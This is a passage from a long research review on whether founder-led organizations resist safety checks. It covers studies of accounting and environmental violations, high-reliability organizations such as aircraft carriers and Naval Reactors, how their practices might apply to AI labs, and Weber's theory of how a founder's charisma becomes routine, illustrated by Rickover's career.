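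In one of their cases, Bradley Harris, finance chief of the property company GMH Communities Trust, wrote to the board in 2006 about pressure from his boss to take aggressive accounting positions. The audit committee concluded that nobody had done anything wrong. The firm decided to restate its earnings and fired Harris on the same day. This looks like the dismissal of a critic, but it could also look like a board replacing the person responsible for accounts it now had to correct.

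Going Concern reports that the size of the chief executive's shareholding did not significantly affect whether he kept his job. Leone and Liu's explanation is that boards expected the firm to lose value without its founder. Boards that protect a founder because they think him irreplaceable are acting on a belief about a person, which is closer to charisma than to control through shares. The belief may be correct, since founders often know things about their firm that no successor does. The evidence on shareholding is not settled. Kowalewski, Majda-Kariozen and Socha (2019), in *Founder Involvement in CEO Turnover*, examined 484 changes of chief executive and likewise found that poorly performing founders were less likely to be fired than outsiders, but they thought founder ownership might protect them similarly.

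All 96 firms in Leone and Liu's study had already had an irregularity, so the study cannot show whether founders cause more of them. Departures after a scandal also cannot show what happened to people who objected beforehand. Research summarised by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2010) found that in the three years before firms materially manipulated their accounts, their finance chiefs left at a higher rate than those at comparable firms. The researchers consider this consistent with finance chiefs losing their jobs for saying no to the chief executive, though some may have resigned in disgust or for unrelated reasons. Chief executives of the manipulating firms had more power than their counterparts elsewhere and stronger financial incentives tied to the share price, so money could explain the pattern as well as authority could. The research did not compare founders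 with non-founders.

### Accounts, lawsuits and secret investigations

Founder-led firms compare better on how often trouble arises. In *Patrolling the Securities Laws*, Bai, Khurana and Wang (2023) studied US listed companies in the S&P 1500 index from 1997 to 2016. Founder-led firms had smaller discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgement about timing. Researchers treat large discretionary accruals as a warning of manipulation. Founder-led firms also had an 11.5% lower risk of securities litigation. They did not have more restatements that reduced earlier profits, or face more SEC accounting enforcement actions, than other firms.

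The SEC nevertheless investigated founder-led firms more often. Most of its investigations are secret, but Bai and colleagues obtained records of closed cases through freedom-of-information requests. The SEC investigated 4.4% of firms in an average year, and founder-led firms were 0.8 percentage points more likely to be investigated. That is an 18% increase on the average, but only about eight extra investigations a year per thousand founder-led firms.

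Bai and colleagues conclude that the regulator is screening for a type of leader. Investigations were more likely where the founder received a large share of top executives' pay, which they use as a measure of power, and where the founder was overconfident or was often searched for online. If so, founders draw suspicion that their firms' accounts do not justify. But some founders may instead be better at avoiding charges. The lower rate of lawsuits is weak evidence of good conduct, because shareholders tend to sue after losing money and the founder-led firms in this sample were more profitable than the others.

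*Three Essays on Risks of Firms Led by Founder-CEOs* (Nishikawa, 2020) also found less litigation against founder-led firms in a sample of US public companies. A separate analysis of S&P 1500 firms from 2001 to 2014 found that founders took more operational risk but less financial risk, which makes sense for someone who wants to attempt difficult things without losing the company. "Operational risk" in finance means how uncertain the business is, and a firm can have plenty of it without endangering anyone.

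*Earnings management around founder CEO reappointments and successions in family firms* reports that listed family firms inflated earnings before reappointing a founder as chief executive, while other family firms did not do so before comparable events. Accounts that are clean on average can therefore hide misconduct when the founder's own position is at stake, which is also when a check on the founder matters most.

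However, an independent board may limit the damage a difficult leader does. *Individualistic CEOs and Financial Misstatements* uses uncommon first names as a measure of individualism and finds that chief executives who have them are 50–60% more likely to misstate their firms' accounts. The link was weaker in firms with an independent board. First names are a weak proxy for character, so this evidence is only suggestive.

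Firms owned by their founding families also committed less wrongdoing than other firms in *Wrongdoing in Publicly Listed Family- and Nonfamily-Owned Firms*, which covers 1,900 US companies from 1999 to 2016. The study counts penalties imposed by government agencies, which averaged about $11 million. Its proposed explanation is that a family risks losing its good name and its control of the firm as well as money. Missing their targets led family firms to commit less wrongdoing and other firms to commit more. This suggests that a shortage of money isn't enough to make firms break rules, and that owners with something besides money to protect may be better able to resist the pressure. But many family firms are run by a descendant or a hired manager, so the study is evidence about ownership and only weak evidence about founders as leaders.

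### Pollution and injuries

A founder who follows accounting rules might still break safety rules. Abebe and Acharya (2022), in *Founder CEOs and corporate environmental violations*, studied major violations by S&P 1500 firms between 2009 and 2018. Founder-led firms were less likely to commit a violation, and committed fewer of them. Abebe and Acharya had expected this because they thought founders are attached to their firms and see themselves as stewards. But the advantage disappeared as firms aged, and among older firms, those led by founders had more violations. Abebe and Acharya had predicted that the advantage would shrink, reasoning that a founder's good influence weakens as a firm grows older and larger. Another possible explanation is that a founder's personal attention can replace procedure in a young firm but not in an old one with many sites.

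This finding is the most direct evidence here on founders and physical harm, and it contradicts a simple version of the suspicion that founders make such harm more likely. But the study counts only violations that regulators discovered, and it does not show whether anyone inside the firm had warned about them.

Bouwman and Indriawan (2025), in *Moral Licensing at the Top*, found that firms polluted around 14% more after their chief executive won a prestigious award. They attribute this to moral licensing, the tendency of people who feel they have proved their goodness to allow themselves worse behaviour. The research on awe suggests that an award could also make subordinates and directors less willing to object, and the rise in pollution is consistent with both explanations. Awards measure admiration from outside the firm, and the winners are not necessarily founders.

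The closest evidence on injuries concerns the breadth of a chief executive's career. *Leading safely* (Zhang, Molchanov and colleagues, 2025) used injury reports that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration collected from workplaces between 2002 and 2011. Firms led by generalists, whose careers had given them broad and transferable management skills, had 12.7% lower rates of injury and illness than other firms. The researchers traced the difference to more careful hiring, lighter workloads and better information within the firm.

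The study did not compare founders with non-founders, so its result does not show that injuries are more common under founders. A founder who has spent a whole career at one company would probably not count as a generalist, but other founders may. The study's example of an exception is Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, whom it describes as a renowned generalist whose company has faced scrutiny over its safety record.

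Zhang and colleagues also review earlier work on workplace safety. Chen and colleagues (2023) linked overconfident chief executives to heavier workloads, a weaker safety culture and worse safety. Bai and colleagues describe overconfidence as common among founders, so it could plausibly lead to more injuries at founder-led firms, though none of these studies tested the full chain from founders to injuries. Haga and colleagues (2022), however, found that a chief executive's structural power can make safety policies more effective, presumably because a powerful leader who wants a policy can get people to follow it.

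Financial pressure also matters, whoever is in charge. Other studies in the same review link injuries to pressure to meet earnings forecasts and difficulty raising finance. The advantage of generalists was larger in firms that faced strong competition or tight finances, which suggests that a leader's background matters most when firms are under pressure to cut corners. If so, the effects of competition and leadership combine.

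### Which founders end up in the samples

Several of these results conflict because the researchers studied different founders. Nishikawa cites earlier studies in which founders ran 40–65% of companies when the companies went public. *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach, 2009) found that founders ran only 11% of the largest US public firms. Many founders retire, sell or lose their jobs before their companies grow that large, and some of the companies fail. A sample of large listed companies would therefore exclude a founder who ignored warnings and ruined the firm early.

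Bennett and colleagues think this may explain why they found poor management and lower productivity among founders, while earlier studies of American public companies found good performance. Their sample included private firms in poorer countries, where founders are more common. Founders of listed American companies have also had to satisfy investors, and may have adopted standard procedures to do so. The favourable results on lawsuits and pollution may therefore apply only to founders who have accepted some outside discipline.

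Differences in age and industry also make founder-led firms hard to compare with others. In the World Management Survey, founder-led firms were on average 25 years old and the others 52. Few people run a company for half a century, so researchers have hardly any old founder-led firms to compare with other old firms, and those few are unusual. This is a reason for caution about the reversal Abebe and Acharya found in older firms. Industry matters because a software company is unlikely to have a chemical spill, whoever runs it. Fahlenbrach also found that founder-led firms spend more on research and capital equipment, which changes the hazards their employees face.

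Researchers can adjust for age and industry, but not easily for why a founder is still in charge. A board may keep a founder because the firm is doing well, in which case good results cause founder leadership instead of the reverse. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying founders who leave for reasons unrelated to the firm's performance. Fitzgerald (2022), in *‘Til death do us part*, studied departures caused by death or illness and found that firms forced to switch to a professional chief executive produced 10% less innovation of their own than comparable firms that kept their founder.

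Bai and colleagues used the same method for SEC investigations. After a founder died or fell ill, the chance of an investigation fell by 18 percentage points relative to founder-led firms that had not lost their founder. The direction supports their main result, but the fall is more than four times the average rate of investigation, so the firms that lost a founder were probably few or atypical. They also estimated the effect of founder leadership using the number of people who founded a company, which is related to whether a founder still runs it. This works only if the number of founders affects investigations in no other way. Co-founders who stay on as directors or executives might restrain the chief executive, and the estimate would then mix the effect of having a founder in charge with the effect of that restraint.

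A founder's death also changes several things at once, so if safety improved afterwards, nobody could tell which change was responsible. The firm loses its founder, any charismatic leader it had and perhaps its controlling shareholder, and it goes through a crisis. The firms where a founder gave up the top job but kept the shares are more informative, because the main owner stayed the same.

### Harm is not the same as resistance

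None of these studies measures resistance to safety checks. They count pollution, injuries, lawsuits or penalties, which depend on how dangerous the work is as well as on whether leaders listen. The closest measure is the dismissal of finance chiefs, who can refuse to approve false accounts, but they report to the chief executive and deal with money rather than physical danger.

Workplaces reported their own injury data, so a firm that discourages employees from reporting accidents may look safer than one that welcomes reports. Product recalls are similarly ambiguous. A company may recall more products because it makes more faulty ones, or because its engineers can persuade the leadership to act on a fault quickly.

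For a direct test, researchers could record how often safety staff at firms with similar hazards asked for a delay, how often the leadership agreed, and how long the people who asked kept their jobs. The comparison that Bennett and colleagues made before and after a founder left the top job would suit this well, particularly if the same safety staff stayed under the successor.

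## How do high-reliability organizations divide authority?

Comparing firms with and without founders does not show how an organization should arrange authority so that a warning leads to action. In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to work out how high-reliability organizations (HROs) avoid accidents, rather than studying accidents themselves. The field's best-known example is a warship with a steep hierarchy, where the most junior sailor on the flight deck can stop aircraft from landing.

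### On the flight deck

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began the project, and Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they first studied the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. At a one-day workshop aboard the carrier USS Carl Vinson, managers from all three organizations concluded that they faced the same challenges. Because the researchers had no earlier literature on which to base their questions, questionnaires were of little use, and they relied on intensive case studies instead.

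Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe life on the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise under four captains. They had expected constant orders and salutes, and often saw them, but the crews ran flight operations as if the organization were almost flat. Officers planned the next day's flying by arguing with one another, in person and by telephone, and each resisted demands that would endanger his own unit. A superior settled the matter by direct order only when they reached an impasse, which was rare.

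Events on the flight deck can move too fast for anyone to appeal up the chain of command. Even the lowest-ranking sailor there has the authority, and in some circumstances the duty, to suspend flight operations immediately without asking a superior. Officers may later review and even criticize the decision, but they do not penalize a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right. This stop authority covers only one kind of action. *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations*, another study of two nuclear-powered carriers, likewise found that men at the lowest levels could make important decisions.

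HRO researchers call the general pattern deference to expertise. In Roberts's summary, decisions follow the hierarchy during routine work, but in emergencies and at high tempo they pass to the people who know most about the problem, whatever their rank. Managers monitor those decisions and intervene only when they see something about to go wrong. Rank still matters, and Rochlin and colleagues call it the "lubricant" of the informal arrangements. Everyone's position is largely settled, and officers of the same rank all benefit when their unit does well, so they have little reason to withhold information or undermine each other.

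Many people also watch each critical task. The arresting gear that stops a landing aircraft uses cables and four engines, which separate teams set by hand for each plane's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people around the ship may listen as the crew repeats the settings. By April 1987 the Enterprise had made 250,000 arrested landings, which required about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft due to a wrong setting. Experienced sailors estimated that the entire US fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years.

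The ships kept up this record even though almost the whole crew changed every forty months or so, and officers rotated even faster. Chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, preserved much of the knowledge as they moved between similar ships, and constant training spread it. A strong captain could still change how a ship worked.

A sailor's power to stop a landing did not extend to the decisions that sent the ship to sea. To save money, the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation for deployment, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise in mid-ocean. Rochlin and colleagues saw higher risks to people and equipment. They describe the Navy as a "can-do" organization, reluctant to admit it is not ready until the situation has become serious.

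Junior members may also fail to use the authority they have. The US submarine Greeneville hit a Japanese fishing vessel in 2001 partly because the sonar operator and another technician did not question their commanding officer, although their job descriptions required them to. APSF (2003), an article in a patient-safety newsletter, describes this as a high-reliability culture becoming a low-reliability one within hours. A written duty to speak up may therefore not be enough. The accident does not show whether the crew deferred to the captain's rank or to him personally.

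### What the five principles require

In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe (2015) summarize the research in five principles. Each principle can be examined for what rules can contribute and what still depends on the people in charge, though the book does not sort them by type of authority.

| Principle | What people do | What rules can provide | What depends on leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
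| Preoccupation with failure | Treat small lapses as possible signs of a larger fault | A duty to report, and protection for those who do | Wanting to hear bad news |
| Reluctance to simplify | Question labels that make a situation look familiar | A second opinion, or a fresh assessment on the day | Letting people reopen a settled plan |
| Sensitivity to operations | Follow what is happening now | Several channels that many people monitor | Paying attention to daily work as well as strategy |
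| Commitment to resilience | Keep the ability to recover from surprises | Training time and spare staff | Protecting both when money is short |
| Deference to expertise | Let the person who knows most decide | A right to act without permission | Accepting decisions that turn out to be mistaken |

All five principles need both rules and leaders. Resilience probably depends most on rules, because a budget can guarantee training no matter who is in charge. Leaders contribute mainly by exercising restraint. Subordinates must respect them enough to trust their promises, but none of the principles requires anyone to think them extraordinary.

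Washington Mutual, an American savings bank that failed in 2008 after about a century in business, had rules for controlling risk, but they did not restrain its leaders. In 2003 its compliance department reviewed 270 loans from a subsidiary that lent to people with poor credit, and judged 40% of them unacceptable. The chief risk officer, James Vanasek, tried and failed to limit loans that required no proof of income, then resigned. His successor, Ron Cathcart, warned the chief executive, Kerry Killinger, who had not founded the bank, that a federal regulator was about to downgrade its rating. According to Weick and Sutcliffe, Killinger said "I don't like to hear bad news" and left before Cathcart had finished answering.

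An earlier edition of *Managing the Unexpected* describes a disaster in which the rules were the problem. In May 2000, firefighters in New Mexico started a controlled burn to clear 300 acres of hazardous undergrowth. Their leader, Mike Powell, had rated its difficulty using a scale posted online, and nobody at five federal agencies had noticed it was the wrong one. On the correct scale, the burn would have been moderately to highly complex, and Powell was not qualified to lead a highly complex burn. At three in the morning, with only six people left to contain a surprisingly active fire, he asked for twenty more. The dispatcher said he could not approve the request and would have to ask a supervisor, who came in at seven. The fire escaped that afternoon. Two days later, high winds drove it towards Los Alamos, where it destroyed 235 homes and 39 laboratory buildings.

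The dispatcher stayed within the limits of his office, as Weber's official should. A rule that let the person at the fire summon help directly would have been more consistent with deference to expertise, and it would not have required an inspiring leader. Both stories illustrate Weick and Sutcliffe's principles but do not test them, because Weick and Sutcliffe applied them to disasters whose outcomes they already knew.

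### Between Weber's types

An aircraft carrier has most of the features of Weber's bureaucracy, but on the flight deck a sailor can halt an operation that an officer wants to continue. Young officers must also learn their jobs from enlisted specialists who know more than they do, and earn those specialists' respect while giving them orders.

Expertise, like charisma, belongs to a person, but colleagues can test a specialist's knowledge, and the specialist can teach it to a successor. A sailor who stops a landing on an aircraft carrier is not claiming to lead the ship, so the captain has no reason to treat him as a rival. The sailor's right to stop the landing is procedural because it passes to whoever takes over the job. Authority on carriers is therefore more procedural than its informality suggests, with an unusual rule that gives different people the power to decide as conditions change.

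Written rules cover only part of the work. Rochlin and colleagues describe the Navy's manuals as a book of historical errors, which lists known mistakes to avoid but gives little guidance on how to do the work well. Crews learn the rest from each other at sea. The Navy can also enforce obedience in ways no civilian employer can, so a company that copied the flight deck's informality without the Navy's discipline might get different results.

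### Objections to the theory

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that good organization could make certain technologies safe, an argument he developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In some systems, parts interact in ways nobody foresaw (interactive complexity), and trouble spreads faster than anyone can respond (tight coupling). He called accidents in such systems "normal" because they are bound to happen eventually. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an article about the debate, quotes his conclusion about Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". On this view, stop authority helps little, because operators may not understand the danger until it is too late. Adding backups can increase the danger by making the system more complex.

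*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that Perrow's categories do not predict accidents well. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, but no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and commercial aircraft rarely crash. He put manufacturing in the safest category, although many refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. Perrow conceded that he might have judged some industries' coupling partly by their accident rates.

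Leveson and colleagues also criticize the HRO researchers, who cited air traffic control as a complex, tightly coupled system that rarely fails. They argue that it is safe because engineers designed it to be loosely coupled. Controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct mistakes in time. If they are right, system design explains some of the safety credited to how these organizations divide authority, and Perrow's pessimism applies to particular designs rather than whole industries.

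The political scientist Scott Sagan collected a history of near misses with American nuclear weapons and argued that organizational politics and secrecy had kept the military from learning from them. Many people on a carrier see or hear a mistake as it happens, but those who know about a near miss with secret weapons may have careers to protect, and outsiders who might object may never hear of it. This is a serious problem for HRO theory, which relies on people reporting small failures. But as Leveson and colleagues observe, the same near misses could show either that the country was lucky or that its defences were robust. Counting near misses cannot settle this without some way of telling how close each came to disaster.

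Leveson and colleagues also question how far stop authority can spread. On an aircraft carrier, a junior sailor can abort a landing but cannot order one, and aborting is almost always safe because the surrounding sky is usually empty. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly into the path of a plane taking off on a crossing runway, and several near misses have happened this way. The pilot and the controller lack the information to prevent this, so whoever designs procedures for the whole airport has to do it. Frontline workers who ignored procedures have sometimes prevented accidents and often caused them, and usually nobody can tell in advance which will happen. An organization can therefore give junior people stop authority most safely where stopping creates no new danger.

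The original organizations had other advantages. By La Porte's own account, they knew almost everything about the technical side of their work, and their technology was relatively stable. Carrier aviation had seen only a few major changes in about 75 years. The researchers watched carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with little loss. In wartime, safety would have to compete with military aims. Leveson and colleagues knew of only one organization that had clearly succeeded in putting safety first, the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme. SUBSAFE aims to prevent submarines from flooding, which rarely conflicts with a submarine's mission.

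The most basic criticism is that the researchers chose organizations with few accidents and then looked for what those organizations had in common. Organizations with many accidents might have the same features. Roberts acknowledges that most studies in the field still use cases chosen this way, and regrets that "HRO" has become a marketing label.

Rochlin's criteria partly solve this problem because they define an HRO mainly by the demands it faces. For example, it must stay reliable to be allowed to keep operating, and it is reluctant to learn by trial and error because it may not survive its first error. Researchers could choose organizations by these demands and then see which ones fail. They could also follow one organization over time, such as the carrier that lost two weeks of preparation, where risks rose while the formal hierarchy stayed the same.

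Among the original sites, air traffic control and the power company valued stable teams, while the carriers constantly replaced their crews. All had good records, so neither stability nor turnover can be essential to reliability.

### Hospitals

Hospitals come closer to a test, because some adopted HRO principles after recognizing how often they harmed patients by accident. Genesis Health System, which serves five hospitals in Iowa, reported that its rate of serious safety events fell over about eight years of changes to its management and culture. The figures come from the organization itself and there was no comparison group, so its safety might have improved anyway. The count also depends on what staff report, as workplace injury figures do, so a fall is hard to interpret without an independent measure of harm.

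Putting safety first is also complicated in medicine because, as Leveson and colleagues point out, withholding a treatment can harm a patient just as giving it can. A nurse who stops an operation may prevent an injury or delay urgent care, so anyone with the right to stop one needs a way to judge quickly which danger is greater.

### Would the model work at an AI lab?

A frontier AI lab may replace its best model several times in eight years, and people disagree about whether labs can learn from older industries at all. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, consider civilian nuclear power the closest parallel among the four industries they examine, because an accident in either field could do more harm than anyone could compensate. They cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance in Japanese nuclear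 governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. They want labs to record how they deal with new dangers and why they accept particular risks.

Some researchers think AI companies could adopt controls from hazardous industries with only minor changes. Others found that hazard analysis methods from aviation and medical devices reveal dangers in machine-learning systems, but that developers must also monitor the systems after release. Kierans and colleagues favour choosing different tools for different kinds of harm. The same selective approach seems best for HRO practices, because each depends on different conditions.

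Deference to expertise depends on experience that AI labs often lack. A chief petty officer may have watched the same procedure thousands of times, but nobody has comparable experience with a model that did not exist a year ago. The person who tested the model knows more than the chief executive about the test results, but may not know much more about how it will behave in situations the tests did not cover.

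Labs also find it harder than carrier crews to learn from small failures. During heavy flight operations, a carrier's crew may set the arresting engines 600 to 1,000 times in a day, and they know what each setting should have been. Labs see many small failures, because users report errors and researchers find ways around safeguards, but they have no reliable way to tell which of these are early signs of a catastrophe. Sailors also share the dangers of the flight deck, whereas most of the people a lab catastrophe would harm work elsewhere.

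Sailors also agree on what a crash is, whereas people at AI labs disagree about which catastrophes are plausible and what evidence would show that one was approaching. One group may see a researcher as the leading expert on a danger while another sees the same person as an alarmist. Someone then has to decide whose expertise counts, and if the founder decides, deferring to experts may amount to deferring to the founder.

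Stop authority might transfer better. Pausing a training run or postponing a release usually creates no immediate danger, which makes it more like aborting a landing on a carrier than at a busy airport. The comparison weakens once customers depend on a model, or if a less careful competitor would benefit from the delay. Delaying a release could also cost a lab weeks of revenue, while breaking off a landing may take only a few minutes. Employees who oppose the delay can leave for a competitor. A lab might therefore let junior staff halt a single experiment but reserve decisions about a major release for its leaders, much as the Navy let sailors stop a landing but not a deployment.

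The lab would also have to decide which activities the right to stop covers. Kierans and colleagues cite an analysis of the risk that companies will use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up research, with less and less human oversight and where regulators can't observe them. A safety check required only before public release would come too late for dangers that arise during internal use.

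Some practices of high-reliability organizations require neither a stable technology nor agreement about catastrophe. A lab could promise not to punish anyone for a mistaken stop, send warnings through several channels and rehearse a pause so that staff know what to do during one. It could also have a separate team look for faults before release, as companies that design computer chips or driverless cars often do. The team's members don't need to share the designers' opinion of the risks, but they do need protection when they find something inconvenient. On a carrier, the Navy enforces the rules, and the captain will eventually move to another post. At a lab where the founder writes the rules, decides promotions and expects to stay, the protection would have to come from someone the founder cannot dismiss.

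## How can a founder's personal rule become a lasting safety system?

An organization that still depends on its founder may lose whatever safety it has when the founder leaves. It lacks rules like the Navy's, which remain in place when a carrier captain moves on after a few years. Weber's theory of routinization explains how personal authority can outlast the person. The best-known case of such authority becoming a lasting safety system is Naval Reactors, the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which Admiral Hyman Rickover founded and ran for 34 years.

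### Why charisma has to change

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber argued that pure charismatic authority exists only while it is forming. For the group to last, that authority must turn into tradition, rules or a mix of both.

Most of the pressure to turn a founder's personal rule into a lasting system comes from the followers. A few enthusiasts may live on gifts, plunder and faith, but the great majority eventually need to make a living from the cause. They want a family life, a regular income and a rank that does not depend on the leader's mood. The leader's staff want these things more than ordinary followers do. Daily administration adds to the pressure, since people need to know who decides what, and somebody has to raise money more dependably than by waiting for donations.

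None of these motives has much to do with safety. Staff who want secure jobs will welcome pay scales and titles but have no special reason to want an inspector. Routinization therefore produces rules, but not necessarily the ones a hazardous operation needs.

Leaders can also resist the shift from personal rule to procedure. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society describes how a charismatic leader's staff tend to expand their own authority and make procedures more orderly at the leader's expense, sometimes to the point of deposing him. The leader may ignore this, accept a smaller role or fight back. One way to fight back is "crisis-mongering", which keeps the movement in too much turmoil for a stable structure to form, so the leader remains indispensable. Safety procedures would be unlikely to become established in such an organization, though its members might struggle to tell an invented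 emergency from a real one.

### Finding a successor

The leader's death or departure brings matters to a head. Weber listed six ways of finding a successor.

| Method | Weber's example | Basis of the successor's right to lead |
|---|---|---|
| Search for someone with particular signs | The Dalai Lama | A match with the signs, which harden into a tradition |
| Oracles, lots or divine judgment | Saul, by tradition the choice of a war oracle | Trust in the technique |
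| Choice by the old leader | Roman dictators | The act of naming, which followers then recognize |
| Choice by the leader's staff | Bishops and popes | At first the rightness of the choice, later the correct procedure |
| Inheritance | Hereditary monarchs | Descent |
| Ritual | Anointed priests and crowned kings | The ceremony, which attaches the gift to an office |

The last method produces what Weber called the charisma of office, in which people believe in the position and the ceremony that confers it rather than in the individual. Swatos, in *Routinization*, explains that such an office lends sanctity to the acts of whoever holds it, regardless of that person's moral character. This could help a safety system, because people might still listen to an unimpressive inspector who holds a revered post. It could equally harm one if a new chief executive inherits trust that only the founder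 had earned. Inheritance carries a similar danger, because an heir's right to rule does not depend on anyone's recognition, so the heir does not have to keep proving their charisma.

Weber thought that when a charismatic mission turned into a set of offices, the holders more often served a ruler's household than a rule-based bureaucracy, which he found mainly in Mediterranean antiquity and the modern West. If the mission becomes a tradition, a movement that began by overturning custom may end up defending it. IBM's dress code is a minor example from business. Thomas Watson wanted salesmen to wear dark suits and white shirts so that they would feel like executives, but decades later the clothes had become a symbol of rigidity. A safety rule can also become a rigid custom if staff keep following it after everyone has forgotten which danger it was for.

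Devotion can also survive routinization. Officials in a modern bureaucracy serve impersonal purposes, but Weber (1978) noted in *Economy and Society* that values such as the state, the church or the enterprise often make those purposes seem sacred and replace a personal master. Someone who questions the enterprise may then meet much the same hostility as a prophet's critic.

Weber also observed that as a charismatic movement settles down, its staff set up training and tests for newcomers. A genuine charismatic leader is strong enough to refuse these requirements, but a successor chosen by the staff is not. A founder's safety rules may therefore bind a successor much more tightly than they bound the founder.

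### Two organizations for alcoholics

Little research has examined whether routinization works as Weber described. The dissertation *How is charisma routinized?* starts from a 1998 remark by the leadership theorists Conger and Kanungo that "we know almost nothing" about the subject. The main exception is a 1986 study by Harrison Trice and Janice Beyer, who compared two American organizations with charismatic founders. Bill Wilson's charisma became part of Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), the mutual-help fellowship he co-founded, but Marty Mann's did not become part of the National Council on Alcoholism, which campaigned to change public attitudes to alcoholism.

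Wilson and his early followers set up an administration that could work without him. They wrote down his account of recovery and the fellowship's principles in the Twelve Steps and Twelve Traditions, and used rites that spread his charisma among members. Mann left no comparable text or body of stories, and people in her field now seldom mention her. Trice and Beyer concluded that routinization depended on five things: an administration separate from the leader, written and oral traditions that carry the mission, rites that pass the charisma to other members, members' continuing identification with the mission, and a successor who resembles the founder and is equally committed.

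The theory is based on only two non-profit organizations, and its factors partly overlap with what they are supposed to explain, since a written tradition is a sign of routinization as well as a cause. Later support is not very independent. *How is charisma routinized?* tested the theory in a computer simulation, but used data from a study Beyer had co-written on SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers.

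The comparison also measures whether a founder's charisma survived, not whether the founder's work did. *Margaret “Marty” Mann's Public Health Message* (Roska, 2013) credits Mann with contributing to the law that created the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, a federal body that funds research. Mann failed by Trice and Beyer's standard, yet part of what she wanted became a government institution. A founder who cares about safety might similarly achieve more through legislation than through loyal disciples.

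*Becoming Bureaucratic* (Awbrey, 2008) traces three stages in AA's history: charismatic authority until 1949, a patriarchal structure with Wilson as father figure until 1971, and then increasingly bureaucratic rule by a central office. Many other researchers have admired AA for avoiding bureaucracy. Narcotics Anonymous adopted the same core beliefs but developed differently. After its own patriarchal period, it returned to charismatic authority under a new leader from 1977 to 1982, before office staff took control. The same written principles are therefore compatible with very different kinds of authority, and routinization can be reversed.

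### Rickover against the Navy

Rickover was an engineering officer with few friends among senior admirals. From 1949 he held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that controlled nuclear technology. If the Navy obstructed him, he could act as an official of the commission. Navy selection boards twice passed him over for promotion in the early 1950s, which would have forced him to retire. Members of Congress intervened, and in 1953 the Navy made him a rear admiral. The first nuclear submarine, USS Nautilus, went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. Rickover stayed on active duty long past the normal retirement age through a series of two-year extensions.

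Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme in an intensely personal way. He interviewed every officer who applied, and is notorious for seating some of them on a chair with shortened front legs and sending others to stand in a closet. He read copies of his staff's correspondence and went to sea for the first trials of nearly every nuclear submarine.

His authority over Congress was much closer to what Weber meant by charismatic authority than his authority over officers was. Officers had practical reasons to obey him, since he decided whether they could serve on nuclear ships. Members of Congress had no such reason, but they repeatedly persuaded the Navy to set aside its ordinary rules on promotion and retirement because they thought he was irreplaceable.

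Rickover nevertheless built a system full of procedure. NASA (2003) studied it during an exchange with the Navy about safety practices. Naval Reactors set conservative technical requirements and checked compliance through audits and reviews. Any critical decision needed the agreement of the programme manager and every technical manager whose component or system it affected, so an engineer responsible for one part of the plant could hold up the decision. The hierarchy was fairly flat, and staff could reach the director quickly. Operators trained for more than a year in classrooms and on working plants before they qualified, and continued training afterwards.

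NASA's team found that Naval Reactors did not need a separate safety office because it had built safety so thoroughly into everyone's work and held people personally accountable for it. Managers were also supposed to seek out disagreement and, if nobody offered a differing opinion, to make sure that someone examined the question critically. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, adds that the programme recorded the reasoning behind every technical requirement. This is a good defence against the fate of IBM's white shirts, because an engineer who wants to change a rule can find out what it was meant to prevent.

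NASA's description is flattering, but a Naval Reactors official helped write and verify it, so it is partly the program's account of itself. It also dates from 21 years after Rickover left, so some of the practices may owe more to his successors. He described the training to Congress in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, so at least that practice goes back to him.

### Who could check Rickover?

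Hardly anyone inside the Navy could restrain Hyman Rickover. His nominal superiors had tried and failed to end his career, and his second post, at the Atomic Energy Commission, let him bypass them. Outside experts on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed his designs, but naval reactors needed no licence from a civilian regulator. Congress could have cut his funds or stopped defending him, but it relied on him for much of what it knew about the programme and had little wish to do either.

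Rickover was usually stricter on reactor safety than the admirals he defeated, who were mostly defending their control over ships, money and careers. His bypassing the hierarchy therefore does not show that he resisted safety checks. But his independence meant that if he became the danger himself, few people were in a position to say so.

In July 1981, Rickover, then 81, took charge of a test during the sea trials of the submarine USS La Jolla. The submerged vessel went from full speed ahead to full speed astern, and the crew lost control of its depth before recovering. John Lehman, the Secretary of the Navy, already wanted to remove Rickover because he thought Rickover's hold on the Navy was harming it. The two also disagreed over shipbuilders' claims for extra payment, which Rickover considered fraudulent. The incident strengthened Lehman's case, and President Reagan did not extend Rickover's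 appointment again. Rickover retired on 31 January 1982.

His departure was therefore an imperfect example of a safety check, because a political superior removed him for several reasons, only one of which was an error at sea. In 1985 Lehman also censured him for accepting gifts worth about $67,000 from the submarine builder General Dynamics. Rickover admitted taking them but denied that they ever affected his decisions. Although he insisted on personal accountability for everyone else, for many years nobody had held him accountable for the gifts.

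### From the man to the office

The day after Rickover retired, Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 (Reagan Library, 1982). One of its stated purposes was "preserving the basic structure, policies, and practices" of the programme, an unusually plain statement of routinization for a government.

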